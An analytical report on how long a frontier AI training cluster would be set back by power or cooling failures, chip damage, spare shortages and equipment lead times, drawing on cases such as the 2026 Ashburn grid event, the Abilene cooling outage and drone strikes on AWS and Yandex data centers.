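Cori had several advantages over a cluster that loses power without warning. The staff had about five hours' notice and spent two to three of them shutting the machine down properly, because they feared a sudden outage might break some parts. Generators kept the network and some of the file systems running throughout. Cori was also much smaller than a frontier training cluster, drawing only 3.9 megawatts.

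Harvard schedules similar periods for restarting its research cluster. For a planned power cut in May 2024, Harvard FAS Research Computing (2024) set aside 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. to restart the systems. The next year, Harvard FAS Research Computing (2025) planned to begin the restart on one day and restore full service by 9 a.m. the next. These are scheduled times, which may include some margin, and both restarts also followed orderly shutdowns.

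An AI cluster of about 100,000 accelerators would therefore probably take 4 to 24 hours to restart, most likely 8 to 12. A four-hour restart would allow about two hours for restoring power and cooling in stages, one for starting and testing servers, and one for failed attempts to launch the job. It would probably require storage that had stayed on backup power and a team that had practiced. Twenty-four hours would cover the eight that Cori took, about eight more for checking storage and stress-testing servers, and several for problems that appear only when the full job runs. With serious damage to the storage, the restart could take more than a day.

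At 100,000 accelerators, this range means losing 0.4 to 2.4 million accelerator-hours, or 0.2 to 1 percent of a 100-day run. That is at least 14 times the average work lost since the last checkpoint at Meta's settings. Replicas could reduce the loss somewhat, because training does not have to wait for the last server. In principle, the first building to recover could load the persistent checkpoint and resume training, and the replicas in the other buildings could join as they became ready.

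## Damaged accelerators and the stock of spares

The estimate of 4 to 24 hours for a cold start assumes that almost every accelerator still works. If many do not, the run has to continue with fewer chips, and the shortage (M in the formula for compute-time lost) keeps growing until replacements arrive. With 45 days of training left and 2 percent of the chips in reserve, losing 5 percent of the chips would add about 1.4 days, and losing 30 percent would add about 17.5 days. A simple loss of cooling probably falls toward the low end of this range, because chips slow down and switch off as they overheat, but the evidence for this is thin.

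### How fast the chips heat up

A chip turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat, and a liquid-cooled chip depends on the coolant to carry that heat away. When cooling stops, the temperature rises at a rate that depends on the power and on how much liquid there is to absorb it:

**Warming rate = power ÷ (coolant mass × specific heat)**

Warming one kilogram of water by 1 °C takes about 4,190 joules. Suppose a rack draws 120 kilowatts and has its own 100 kilograms of water. If the pumps keep circulating the water but nothing removes its heat, the water warms by about 0.29 °C a second, or 20 °C in 70 seconds. If the pumps stop too, the chips can heat only the water and metal right next to them, so they warm faster.

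Two published models allow a rough check. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) assumes that an eight-GPU server, including its metal and water, absorbs 12,000 joules for each degree of warming. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) considers a 25-kilogram computing module in orbit, to which the same formula applies. The table uses an assumed draw of 1.2 kilowatts for each GPU in the server, which a GB200 can reach.

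| Illustrative case | Power | Warming rate | Time to warm by 20 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack with 100 kg of water | 120 kW | 0.29 °C per second | 70 seconds |
| Eight-GPU server | 9.6 kW | 0.8 °C per second | 25 seconds |
| 25 kg module | 5 kW | 0.4 °C per second | 50 seconds |

Measurements of how quickly servers respond to a loss of cooling are scarce and mostly old. *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, a 2025 call for research proposals from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, cites some. Liquid-cooled servers running at full load began to slow down about 30 seconds after the coolant stopped flowing, while air-cooled servers respond over 5 to 10 minutes. But the liquid-cooled servers in that study used at most 160 watts each, so current ones may slow down sooner. Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection*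 claims that a high-power chip can reach its limit in under a second. Vertiv sells such protection, and its figure is probably an extreme case.

A partial cooling failure leaves much more time to respond. In *Exploring the Impact of CRAH Unit Partial Failure in Hybrid-Cooled Data Centers* (2024), Heydari, Gharaibeh and colleagues ran three liquid-cooled racks at 129 kilowatts, with electric heaters in place of chips, then switched off one of the two units that cooled the room's air. The coolant kept flowing but warmed from about 40 to 45 °C. The hottest heater took 15 minutes to rise from 80 °C to the test's limit of 85 °C, and it returned to 80 °C once the unit was running again. According to Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026), many real faults never cause that much heating because redundant pumps or cooling units take over.

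Designers can gain time by adding a small storage tank or larger pipes, so that there is more liquid to warm, according to the magazine of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Doubling the water in the first example would double the 70 seconds. Davis and Bizo (2023), in *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling*, recommend backup power for the coolant pumps. They add that servers submerged in a tank of liquid can run for minutes after a pump failure, while most systems with plates on the chips have only seconds.

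### Throttling and shutdown

An overheating chip throttles, meaning it lowers its clock speed to use less power and produce less heat. *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026) reports that throttling begins at about 85 °C on the V100, an older Nvidia GPU. Operators normally keep chips well below that temperature, but newer designs use warm coolant to save energy. Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* describes coolant that enters the company's Rubin systems at up to 45 °C. A chip is always hotter than its coolant, so the margin before throttling can be fairly small.

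If throttling is not enough, the chip or server switches off. This stops the heating because electricity is the only source of heat, and the heat already in the chip spreads into the surrounding metal. The shutdown has to be automatic. According to calculations in the orbital study, it must cut the power within a few seconds at most, and moving the work to other machines takes too long to protect the chips.

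*Cobalt* (2018) describes an accidental example of automatic shutdown at the LOFAR radio telescope. Nvidia K10 GPUs in a poorly ventilated case idled at about 70 °C and switched off under load before any test could finish. The team fitted baffles to direct more air over the GPUs, which brought them down to acceptable temperatures. The system was small and its chips were much less powerful than those used in frontier training, so the example shows only that automatic shutdown can work.

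An orderly shutdown, in which the site cuts power to its racks as soon as coolant flow drops, should be even gentler on the chips. They may never reach their own temperature limits, and there may be time to save a final checkpoint.

However, Davis and Bizo list chip damage as a possible result of a pump failure, alongside throttling and shutdown. An ASHRAE bulletin warned that a loss of cooling "can be catastrophic" for the most powerful chips, according to Data Center Dynamics' *ASHRAE publishes liquid cooling guidelines as chip power moves into uncharted territory*. Vertiv argues that shutdown saves the processor, but that the memory, power regulators and storage around it may lack equivalent protection and suffer more from lingering heat. An accelerator with a burnt-out power regulator can't be used in the run until someone repairs it, even if its processor is intact.

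None of these guides and tests show what share of chips a sudden loss of cooling would destroy. ASHRAE says there is no published data even on how quickly the coolant's temperature can safely rise. It planned tests with chips of up to 1,000 watts, to begin in April 2026 or later. Any estimate is therefore a guess, but if the automatic shutdown works, a loss of well under 5 percent of the chips seems most likely, because they spend little time above their normal temperatures. Losing 30 percent would probably take leaks, fire or electrical damage as well.

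### Sudden damage and shortened life

Water is the most obvious cause of sudden damage. A leak inside a server quickly causes short circuits, and Davis and Bizo write that the operator typically has to replace all the hardware. The water may also spill onto other servers in the rack, and repairs will probably require switching off everything on the same coolant loop. Some systems avoid short circuits by using a nonconductive liquid. A single leak does little harm to a frontier run. A rack of 72 GPUs is less than 0.1 percent of a cluster of 100,000, so leaks would have to ruin about 70 racks to destroy 5 percent of the GPUs.

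Condensation is a related risk. Water can form on pipes and circuit boards if the coolant is colder than the dew point, the temperature at which moisture in the air turns to liquid. *A GPU-based Correlator X-engine Implemented on the CHIME Pathfinder* (2015) describes computing equipment for a radio telescope in Canada that prevents this with a valve, which sends some of the warm coolant straight back around the loop in winter. Coolant at 45 °C makes condensation very unlikely in normal operation, but the risk could be higher during a restart if the building has become humid and the coolant has gone cold.

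Brief voltage surges or dips, called transients, can occur when power fails or returns. Power supplies absorb most of them. A large surge can destroy a component at once, while a smaller one may weaken it so that it fails weeks later.

Heat also shortens a chip's life gradually. Engineers usually estimate this with the Arrhenius relation, which originally described how chemical reactions speed up with temperature:

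**Acceleration = exp[(E/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]**

T₁ is the normal temperature and T₂ the higher one, both in kelvins. E is the activation energy, which measures how sensitive a particular kind of wear is to heat, and k is Boltzmann's constant. At a typical E of 0.7 electronvolts, a chip wears about 5.5 times as fast at 85 °C as at 60 °C, and about 18 times as fast at 105 °C. Ten minutes at 105 °C would age it by about three hours, which is trivial for a part that should last years. A month at 85 °C would age it by more than five months. Weeks of poor cooling therefore shorten a chip's life more than brief overheating does, unless the overheating is severe enough to cause sudden damage, which the relation does not cover.

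Every shutdown also puts the chips through a thermal cycle. Different materials shrink by different amounts as they cool, which strains the solder joints between them. By a common rule of thumb, doubling the temperature swing cuts the number of cycles a joint can survive to about a quarter. A blackout adds only one large cycle, perhaps from 60 °C to room temperature, which uses up little of a healthy joint's life but may break one that was already about to fail.

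Weakened chips could delay the run more than destroyed ones if there were enough of them. With a failure every 50 minutes, the lowest rate considered earlier for 100,000 GPUs, a cluster trains for 80 percent of the time. If the stop doubled that rate, the cluster would train for only 60 percent of the time, and the remaining 45 days of the run would take 60 days. With independent replicas, the three-minute stalls alone would add about 3 days instead of 15. Doubling is an extreme assumption, since operators would test the chips and remove those that kept failing.

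### Heat, power and failures in the field

If moderate heat wore GPUs out quickly, those in the hotter parts of a large computer should fail more often. This happened on the Titan supercomputer, which ran 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs from 2012 to 2019 (*The Economics of Spatial Coordination in Critical Infrastructure Investment*, 2025). Each cabinet held three stacked cages of GPUs, and rising heat made the top cage the warmest. *SSH-Net* (2026) found that GPUs in the top cage tended to have their first failure sooner than those in the bottom one. But when Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which operated Titan, compared it with several of its other supercomputers, Titan was the only one where hotter areas appeared to have more failures.

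Studies of newer GPUs have found little link between temperature and memory errors. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025) examined three clusters and found no strong correlation between memory errors and temperature, power or utilization. On Summit, a supercomputer with 27,648 V100 GPUs, serious memory errors were more common with high power consumption but not with higher temperatures.

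*From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) reports that temperature and power readings from more than 1,000 GPUs at ByteDance often shifted in the eight hours before certain kinds of failure. These shifts could help operators remove weak chips after a restart, but they do not show that heat caused the faults, because the fault itself may make a chip run hotter.

Power disturbances are rarer, so there is less data on them. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,168 GPUs in the University of Illinois's Delta system over 855 days. Delta had eight system-wide outages in that time, one of them because a tornado made the power supply fluctuate. One event on a system of that size is not enough to estimate what a blackout would do to 100,000 GPUs.

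All these studies compare chips that a working cooling system kept within a fairly narrow range of temperatures, so they provide little evidence about a sudden loss of cooling. The same is true of Meta's table of interruptions on 32,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues attribute 78 percent of the interruptions to hardware, including 18 percent to devices on the servers' internal PCIe connections. They attribute only 0.3 percent to cooling, and one more interruption to a GPU's temperature sensor or the material that conducts heat away from the chip.

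That low figure is encouraging for everyday operation but is almost no help in estimating the damage from an attack. Redundant equipment keeps most ordinary cooling faults from interrupting the training job, and the rest tend to affect a few servers, whereas sabotage could affect many racks at once. The table also counts interruptions rather than destroyed chips, so a cooling failure that ruined a thousand GPUs would add just one to the total.

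### Equipment that wears out in normal use

The abrupt power swings of synchronous training are already straining some of the facility's equipment. For *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, Malik (2026) interviewed more than three dozen power experts, almost all of whom said the physical stress was evident. According to one equipment developer, a 1-gigawatt site may draw 1.5 gigawatts for a split second.

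Batteries, generators and cooling systems have malfunctioned or worn out much sooner than expected. Operators have sometimes had to replace the batteries that smooth power swings within months or even weeks. Cranks have broken off small gas engines. An unnamed source told Malik that turbines had cracked at Colossus, xAI's site in Memphis, which now has batteries to reduce the strain. Worn or cracked equipment can also cause an arc flash, in which current jumps through the air between conductors. The head of UL Solutions, which tests and certifies equipment, said this could damage AI chips.

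Power draw already drops nearly as much between training steps as it does in a sudden stop, so a sudden stop strains the power equipment less than it might seem. But a site with worn batteries or generators has less backup power when something else fails, and it may take longer to recover.

A person involved in financing data centers also told Malik that some are available only about 80 percent of the time. A training site with that availability would lose about 20 days in every 100 without any sabotage, so a ten-day outage would set it back by only about eight days of expected work. The claim comes from one unnamed person, though, and leading developers may well do better.

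### How many spares a cluster keeps

Some spares are warm standbys, servers that are already running and can join the job within minutes. Others sit idle or in storage, and technicians have to install and test them before use. Warm standbys are best for ordinary failures, where minutes matter. After a stop that lasts a day or more, the total number of working spares matters much more than how quickly they can start.

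The number of spare GPUs varies widely across published designs. Salpekar and colleagues describe reserving "a few GPUs" to speed up restarts. The 504-GPU cluster described earlier trained on 480 GPUs, which left 24, or 4.8 percent, outside the job. Cui and colleagues calculate that large systems built from servers like Delta's would need 5 to 20 percent more capacity to cover GPU failures, at a cost of over $1 million a month in their example. Delta's servers were available 99.5 percent of the time on average, and at 99.9 percent the extra capacity could be a quarter of the size. Some recoveries were very slow, and one server was out of service for 23 hours after a GPU fault while it waited for other jobs to finish and then rebooted.

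A reserve of 2 percent is therefore a cautious assumption for a frontier cluster. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs in eight-GPU servers would have 2,000 spare GPUs, or 250 servers. Some of these spares would already be in use when the stop came. At the rate Meta recorded on 32,000 GPUs, a cluster of this size would have about 22 hardware interruptions a day. If each put a server out of service for three days, about 67 spares would be in use at any time, more than a quarter of the reserve.

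Standbys in the same rooms as the rest of the cluster are exposed to the same heat and water. If a stop ruins 30 percent of all the chips, it will probably ruin about 30 percent of the standbys too. A 2 percent reserve would then shrink to 1.4 percent, which is only a small difference. Spares kept in another building would avoid the problem, but they take longer to install.

### How a shortage slows the run

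The shortfall, g, is the share of the cluster that the developer cannot replace:

**g = damaged share − spare share**

If there are enough spares, g is zero. Otherwise the run continues at a speed of 1 − g, assuming that speed is proportional to the number of working chips. Work that would have taken T days at full strength now takes T/(1 − g). Subtracting the original T gives the delay:

**Added time = T × g/(1 − g)**

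If replacements arrive after L days, before the run ends, the delay is shorter. The run loses a share g of each day until they arrive, which adds g × L days. The table shows both cases for a run with 45 days left and 2 percent spares.

| Damaged share | Shortfall | Added time with no replacements | Added time if replacements arrive after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 3% | 1.4 days | 0.9 days |
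| 10% | 8% | 3.9 days | 2.4 days |
| 30% | 28% | 17.5 days | 8.4 days |

At 100,000 accelerators, the 1.4-day delay equals about 3.3 million accelerator-hours and the 17.5-day delay equals 42 million. The delay also depends on how much of the run is left when it stops. With 90 days left, both delays would double. With 10 days left, even 30 percent damage would add only about 4 days, and the developer might choose to end the run early.

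### Why linked chips can make the shortfall larger

Chips are not fully interchangeable in practice, although the formula treats them as if they were. Nvidia sells its GB200 chips in racks of 72 GPUs with very fast connections between them, and developers often divide a large model among the GPUs in such a group. If one fails, a spare in another rack is a poor substitute because communication between racks is slower. In Meta's network, latency between racks in the same part of a building is 7 times that within a rack, and latency between buildings is 30 times that within a rack. A few failures can therefore make a whole group unusable in its normal arrangement.

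The effect depends on where the damage is. Suppose a stop destroys 5 percent of the GPUs. If the destroyed GPUs are all in the same racks, the cluster loses little beyond those racks, so the shortfall is still 3 percent. If they are scattered at random, only about 2.5 percent of the racks still have all 72 GPUs working.

Engineers would then rebuild complete racks from the working parts. The GPUs sit in trays of four, so damage scattered across 5 percent of them would leave about 18.5 percent of trays with at least one dead GPU. If the team could only swap whole trays, the shortfall after using 2 percent spares would be 16.5 percent, and the delay would be about 9 days instead of 1.4. The shortfall would shrink as technicians repaired the trays, but the repairs could take weeks.

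A developer can prepare for scattered failures by using only part of each rack. If the job needs 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack, about 99 percent of racks would still have enough after 5 percent of GPUs failed at random. This reserve does not help if an entire rack is lost, because the spare GPUs in other racks cannot easily form a new group. To cover both kinds of damage, the developer needs some spare GPUs within racks and some complete spare racks.

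Large replicas cause a similar rounding problem. If a job with 12 replicas, like Meta's test, were missing 3 percent of its GPUs, at least one replica could not run at its normal size. If engineers could concentrate the missing GPUs in one replica, the job would lose a twelfth of its speed, adding about 4 days to a run with 45 days left. They could recover most of the loss by changing the size of the replicas, but this would require new testing.

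### Getting replacements

Delivery times for accelerators change with the market and differ between buyers, so the 30 days in the table is only an assumption. Delivery time matters most when the damage is severe. Each extra week of waiting adds about two days to the run if the shortfall is 28 percent, but only about five hours if it is 3 percent. With the 28 percent shortfall, the run would finish after about 62 days even without replacements, and any that arrived later would help only the next run.

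Who gets replacement chips first probably depends mostly on existing contracts. A leading developer or its cloud provider probably has large orders on the way already and could redirect some of them to the damaged site. It could also take matching chips from less urgent work or, if the damage were severe, borrow a whole cluster elsewhere. A smaller company might have to wait its turn. A government could ask a manufacturer to supply a government project first, but this would not help much if the factory had no finished chips of the right type.

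Replacements also have to be compatible with the existing cluster. A newer generation may need different racks, more power or a different coolant temperature, and mixing generations in one synchronous job can leave the faster chips idle while the slower ones finish. If the developer redirects an order of chips meant for another project, it may finish its current run sooner but start the next one later.

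## How long power and cooling take to restore

Replacement chips cannot run until the building can power and cool them. The outage, D in the formula for compute-time lost, can last from a few seconds to many months, so most estimates of the total setback depend mainly on it. On 100,000 accelerators, each day without power or cooling loses 2.4 million accelerator-hours, or 1 percent of a 100-day run. That is about 86 times the average work lost since the last checkpoint at Meta's settings.

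The length of an outage depends mainly on what engineers have to fix. If the fault is on the grid and nothing at the site has broken, power can return within minutes. Faulty cooling equipment may take days to fix if the parts are at hand. Damage to the building or to large electrical equipment can take months to repair. Four events in 2026 cover most of this range, though only one involved a site that trains frontier models.

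| Event | Cause | What needed repair | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashburn, Virginia | Accident | A power line outside the data centers | Under 30 minutes |
| Abilene, Texas | Winter weather | Parts of the liquid cooling | Several days |
| Yandex, Russia | Drone strikes | Data center buildings, servers and storage | About six weeks for cloud services, unknown for the supercomputers |
| Amazon, UAE and Bahrain | Drone strikes | Structures, power supply and water damage | More than six months, and unfinished |

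### A line fault in Virginia

Ashburn, in northern Virginia, has one of the world's densest concentrations of data centers. On the morning of July 22, 2026, a conductor pulled loose on a nearby 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. Protective equipment cleared the fault within about a twentieth of a second, but the disturbance made many data centers disconnect from the grid and switch to backup power. The sudden drop in demand then raised the grid's voltage, and a second group disconnected.

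Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, reports that data centers moved about 3,800 megawatts of load off the grid, enough to run 25 clusters like Meta's. It was the largest transfer of this kind PJM, the regional grid operator, had experienced. According to preliminary findings from Dominion Energy, the local utility, the data centers moved back to the grid within 30 minutes.

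There was no shortage of electricity. PJM rebalanced supply and demand within nine minutes, and one of its officials complained that data centers disconnect too early over faults that the grid has handled properly. Two smaller events, in July 2024 and February 2025, each took about 1,500 megawatts of demand off the grid. Reconnecting can take longer than it did in Ashburn. In the 2024 event, 60 data centers stayed off the grid for hours because they did not reconnect automatically, according to ServerNews' *Сбой в «Аллее дата-центров» привёл к мгновенному отключению 3 ГВт мощностей* (2026).

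Savalia explains in *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026) that a data center with a full set of batteries and generators loses almost nothing in an event like this, because its computers keep running. Neither PJM nor Dominion reported that a training run stopped, and most of the affected sites probably do other kinds of work.

A training site that omits batteries and generators for its GPUs, as Microsoft's design does, might lose the whole job as soon as power fails. Even then, a half-hour outage would account for only a small part of the loss. On 100,000 chips it wastes 50,000 accelerator-hours, at most an eighth of what the cold start afterwards would waste. A one-second interruption that brings down every server therefore wastes nearly as much computing time as a half-hour one, so a developer worried about short outages should work on its restart procedure first.

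New rules may make these events rarer. In July 2026 the US energy regulator, FERC, ordered the body that sets grid reliability standards to submit its first requirements for large computing sites by the end of the year. Requirements to stay connected through brief voltage disturbances should follow in 2027. These would mainly protect the grid, but a site whose equipment tolerates a short voltage dip is also less likely to lose its training job.

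### Winter weather in Abilene

The cooling failure at OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, is more relevant to frontier training. The developer Crusoe built the campus, and Oracle supplies its computing to OpenAI. Early in 2026, winter weather disrupted parts of the liquid cooling and put several buildings out of service for multiple days, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled* and TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*. Both articles rely on Bloomberg, so they count as one source.

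The cause and rough length of the outage seem fairly well established, but the articles give no exact dates and do not identify the part that failed, and it is unclear how much computing OpenAI lost. Oracle said in March that two of the eight planned buildings were fully operational, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*, and those two were running both training and inference (the everyday use of finished models). If only two were in service at the time of the outage, the "several" that went offline must have included some that Crusoe was still preparing.

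Oracle called the press coverage of Abilene "false and incorrect," but its rebuttal addressed the site's expansion and the companies' working relationship. According to Tom's Hardware, Oracle did not specifically deny the outage.

Each of the eight buildings should draw about 150 megawatts (1.2 gigawatts in total), as much as Meta's 83,000-GPU cluster. If a finished building holds a similar number of GPUs, losing one for three days would waste about 6 million accelerator-hours. If a fully synchronous run were spread over two such buildings, a three-day fault in one would stop work in both and waste about 12 million, unless the developer could continue with the replicas in the other.

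A cooling failure that crews can repair on site could plausibly take several days to fix. In that time they would find the fault, repair or replace the damaged parts, refill the system if necessary and test it before the chips go back to full load. Sabotage with the same physical effect would probably take somewhat longer. Crews dealing with frost know what to look for, but after an attack they would have to check equipment that appeared to be working, and the police might close off part of the site. A reasonable guess is that this would add a few days, but there is no good public case to measure it by.

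### Drone strikes on Amazon's data centers

The longest of the four outages began in early March 2026, when Iran retaliated for an American and Israeli military campaign. Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Another drone exploded near an AWS site in Bahrain. In its first notice, AWS reported structural damage, interrupted power and water damage from fighting the fires, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026).

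AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of one or more data centers kept separate so that a fault in one zone doesn't stop the others. The first strikes disabled one zone in Bahrain. In April a second zone there failed, which took the whole region offline. On April 30, AWS said recovery in the UAE would take several months. Its status page still listed 37 services in the UAE region as disrupted, and the company had stopped billing customers there, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).

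The estimate of several months proved too optimistic. In mid-September, six and a half months after the first strikes, AWS said it could not restore access to data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones. Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) reports that AWS expected to give its next updates on the UAE in the coming months and on Bahrain in early 2027, about ten months after the first strikes.

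Repairs accounted for only part of that time. Centrum.cz's *Cloud není připraven na válku* (2026), a Czech news report, says Iran's Revolutionary Guards claim to have destroyed the Bahrain site with a missile on July 21. The Guards are a party to the war and may be exaggerating, but if the claim is even partly true, the site was damaged again before it had recovered from the earlier damage. A company also has little reason to hurry expensive equipment into a building that may be hit again. In peacetime, the same initial damage might have taken less time to repair.

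Stopping 100,000 accelerators for six and a half months would waste about 475 million accelerator-hours, almost twice as many as the entire 100-day run needs. No developer would wait that long if it had any other hardware. For outages this long, the delay depends on how soon the run can continue elsewhere, so D is no longer a good measure of it.

A developer that kept its only checkpoints in two zones of the same region could lose them all, even though the zones are in separate buildings. In Bahrain, the damage spread to more than one zone and exceeded what AWS had designed its services to withstand. Most customers avoided losing data because AWS advised them to leave after the first strike, and they moved before the second zone failed in April. A frontier developer might not get several weeks' notice, but it would need far less, since it could copy a checkpoint to another region within an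 hour over a fast link. It would still have to make that copy before the facility stopped.

### Drone strikes on Yandex

The strikes on Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, are the closest case to an attack on AI training. Between October 8 and 11, 2026, Ukrainian drones hit its data centers in Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir. The Sasovo and Vladimir centers stopped completely, and several modules failed at Kaluga, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс» заявил о возвращении к привычному режиму работы облаков* (2026).

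Yandex's three machine-learning supercomputers were at the two sites that stopped. CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026) places Chervonenkis and Lyapunov in Sasovo and Galushkin in Vladimir. All three use Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020. Chervonenkis has 1,592 of them according to Yandex's *Supercomputers*, Lyapunov has 1,096 according to ICT.Moscow's *Lyapunov* (2021), and Galushkin has roughly 1,100. Together they have about 3,800 GPUs, less than 4 percent of the number in a frontier cluster, and each A100 is much slower than a current chip.

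There are two conflicting accounts of what happened to the machines. The first comes from T-invariant, an independent Russian-language science publication that interviewed four computing specialists. Meduza republished the article in English on October 15 as *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026). The specialists were convinced that Yandex's computing capacity was seriously damaged. They thought that even where flames had not reached the racks, smoke could have left soot, which conducts electricity and corrodes metal, on the circuit boards. They expected cleaning to take months, and a summary by UA.News, *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026), gives a figure of up to half a year. Replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years because sanctions make them hard for a Russian company to buy.

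Yandex gave the second account on October 26. It said that all three supercomputers were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer locations, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). Once back online, they would again support the company's services and train language models. CNews notes that Yandex did not say when that would happen.

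Neither account is independently confirmed. The specialists inferred the damage from the design of the buildings and the reports of fire, and nothing in the articles indicates that any of them had examined the machines. Yandex could examine them, but it also has customers and investors to reassure. Its statement is probably the better evidence on whether the hardware survived, because it is specific and the company would look foolish if the machines never returned. Read loosely, "unharmed" could still allow for a few damaged servers. In both accounts, the supercomputers were out of action for more than two weeks.

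By early December, no one had publicly confirmed that training on Yandex's supercomputers had resumed. On December 2, Yandex held a long public briefing on its recovery. Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) covers what engineers said about file storage, payments, taxis and the cloud, but does not mention the supercomputers. They may have been running for weeks without an announcement, or they may still be waiting for power, cooling or network connections at their new sites.

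By October 26, the three machines had lost about 1.6 million GPU-hours. If they were still off on December 2, the loss had reached about 4.9 million. A 100,000-accelerator cluster would lose that much in two days offline, but for Yandex it would mean nearly eight weeks without its best-known training hardware.

Yandex's cloud recovered faster than AWS's did in the Gulf. Some of its AI services for businesses were working again by October 14, according to Vedomosti's *Yandex Cloud восстановила работу части ИИ-сервисов после сбоя* (2026). Key cloud services were back on October 23. The company told customers that the effects of the strikes had ended on November 18, six weeks after they began. Yandex could not recover 2.84 percent of its cloud customers' data, because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had no backup copies on the platform.

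Much of this work was relocation rather than repair. Yandex opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, a job that normally takes months, and arranged for other providers to take on some of its customers. The six weeks therefore measure how quickly a large company restored its services. The struck buildings may take much longer. Training also had to compete with more urgent work. The payments team restored transfers and purchases first, then loans and transaction histories. A company in that position is unlikely to use its first available megawatts to train a language model.

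Moving a frontier cluster would be far harder. Lyapunov draws 323 kilowatts, which many ordinary data centers could supply from spare capacity. Meta's cluster draws more than 400 times as much and needs liquid cooling. The Yandex machines were also independent of one another, so the company could put them in different buildings without having to rebuild a single network.

### What the strikes can and cannot show

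A failure confined to power or cooling should be quicker to repair than drone strike damage, because the building, the network and most of the servers should still be intact. A drone strike can damage walls, cables, servers and storage all at once, and firefighting adds water. Crews then have to make the building safe before they can inspect anything inside it. Recovery times from drone strikes should therefore not be used as typical figures for power or cooling failures alone.

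They do not set a firm upper limit either. A fault that damages only one large piece of equipment can take months to repair if a factory has to build the replacement. The site would look almost undamaged during that time.

The strikes are better evidence about how companies recover. Both companies restored much of their customers' work by moving it, long before they finished repairing the buildings. In both cases, the customers who lost data were those with no copy elsewhere. Early damage estimates may be wrong in either direction. AWS expected to recover within several months but was still far from finished in September, while the outside specialists may have been too pessimistic about Yandex's supercomputers.

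The best-known cases are probably also worse than average. VK, another Russian internet company, said its services continued as normal after a drone hit one of its data centers on the night of October 17 to 18. Vedomosti covered the attack in two sentences. An attack that interrupts nothing attracts less attention than one that shuts down payments across a country, so a list of famous outages overstates how long a typical attack would stop a site.

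### Waiting for equipment

If crews cannot repair a part on site, the outage depends largely on how long a replacement takes to arrive:

**D = inspection + wait for the slowest essential part + installation and testing**

When several parts need replacing, the length of the outage depends on the one that takes longest to arrive, because the site can receive the others in the meantime. If inspection takes three days, a spare takes two days to arrive from a warehouse, and installation takes a week, the outage lasts 12 days. If the operator has to order the same part from a factory with a six-month queue, the outage lasts more than six months, even though the repair work is the same.

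Waits for electrical equipment have been long since the early 2020s, because data centers, utilities and renewable energy projects all buy the same products. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks in mid-2025. The table gives approximate waits for new equipment in 2024 and 2025, and what can substitute for it. The ranges are planning assumptions, since waits vary with size, maker and contract, and some may have changed by late 2026.

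| Equipment | What it does | Approximate wait when ordered new | What can stand in sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large transformer | Lowers the voltage from the grid | 2 to 4 years | A utility's spare or a mobile transformer, often within weeks |
| Switchgear | Connects, isolates and protects circuits | 9 to 18 months | Rented or refurbished units, or a temporary connection through healthy circuits, within days or weeks |
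| Large chiller | Removes heat from the coolant | 5 to 12 months | Rented chillers, within days or weeks |
| Large generator | Supplies backup power | 1 to 2 years | Rented generators, within days |

The waits in the third column are for ordinary orders, and a damaged site would rarely have to wait that long. As with chips, a large developer can usually divert equipment from its other projects, though this delays them. Manufacturers may also put an urgent repair ahead of routine work if the customer is important enough or pays enough.

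Most large sites have spare power and cooling equipment. If one of five chillers fails and four can carry the load, the operator can wait months for a replacement without losing any training. With less spare capacity, the site might lose a fifth of its cooling and have to switch off some racks. A long wait for replacements stops training completely only when the damage exceeds the spare capacity and temporary equipment can't cover the shortfall.

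A site that normally runs on the grid can train without a generator. Losing one matters only if the grid also fails, or if a site makes its own electricity, as some new AI campuses do while they wait for a grid connection.

### What temporary plant can do

Temporary equipment is most useful for small failures. A large rented chiller removes roughly 1.5 megawatts of heat, so replacing a tenth of the cooling at a 150-megawatt site would take about ten chillers, which is a large but ordinary order. Replacing all of it would take about 100, plus the pipes, pumps and cable to connect them, and suppliers might not have that many available nearby. A shortage would be more likely in a hot summer, since hospitals and factories rent the same machines.

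xAI's experience in Memphis suggests that temporary equipment can work at this scale. In 2024 the company took 122 days to fit out a building and install its first 100,000 GPUs, which it ran partly on mobile gas turbines because the grid connection was not ready. A damaged site would already have the building and chips, so replacing only its power supply should be quicker, assuming turbines and fuel are available. But xAI had chosen its equipment in advance, and an operator recovering from an attack would first have to assess the damage.

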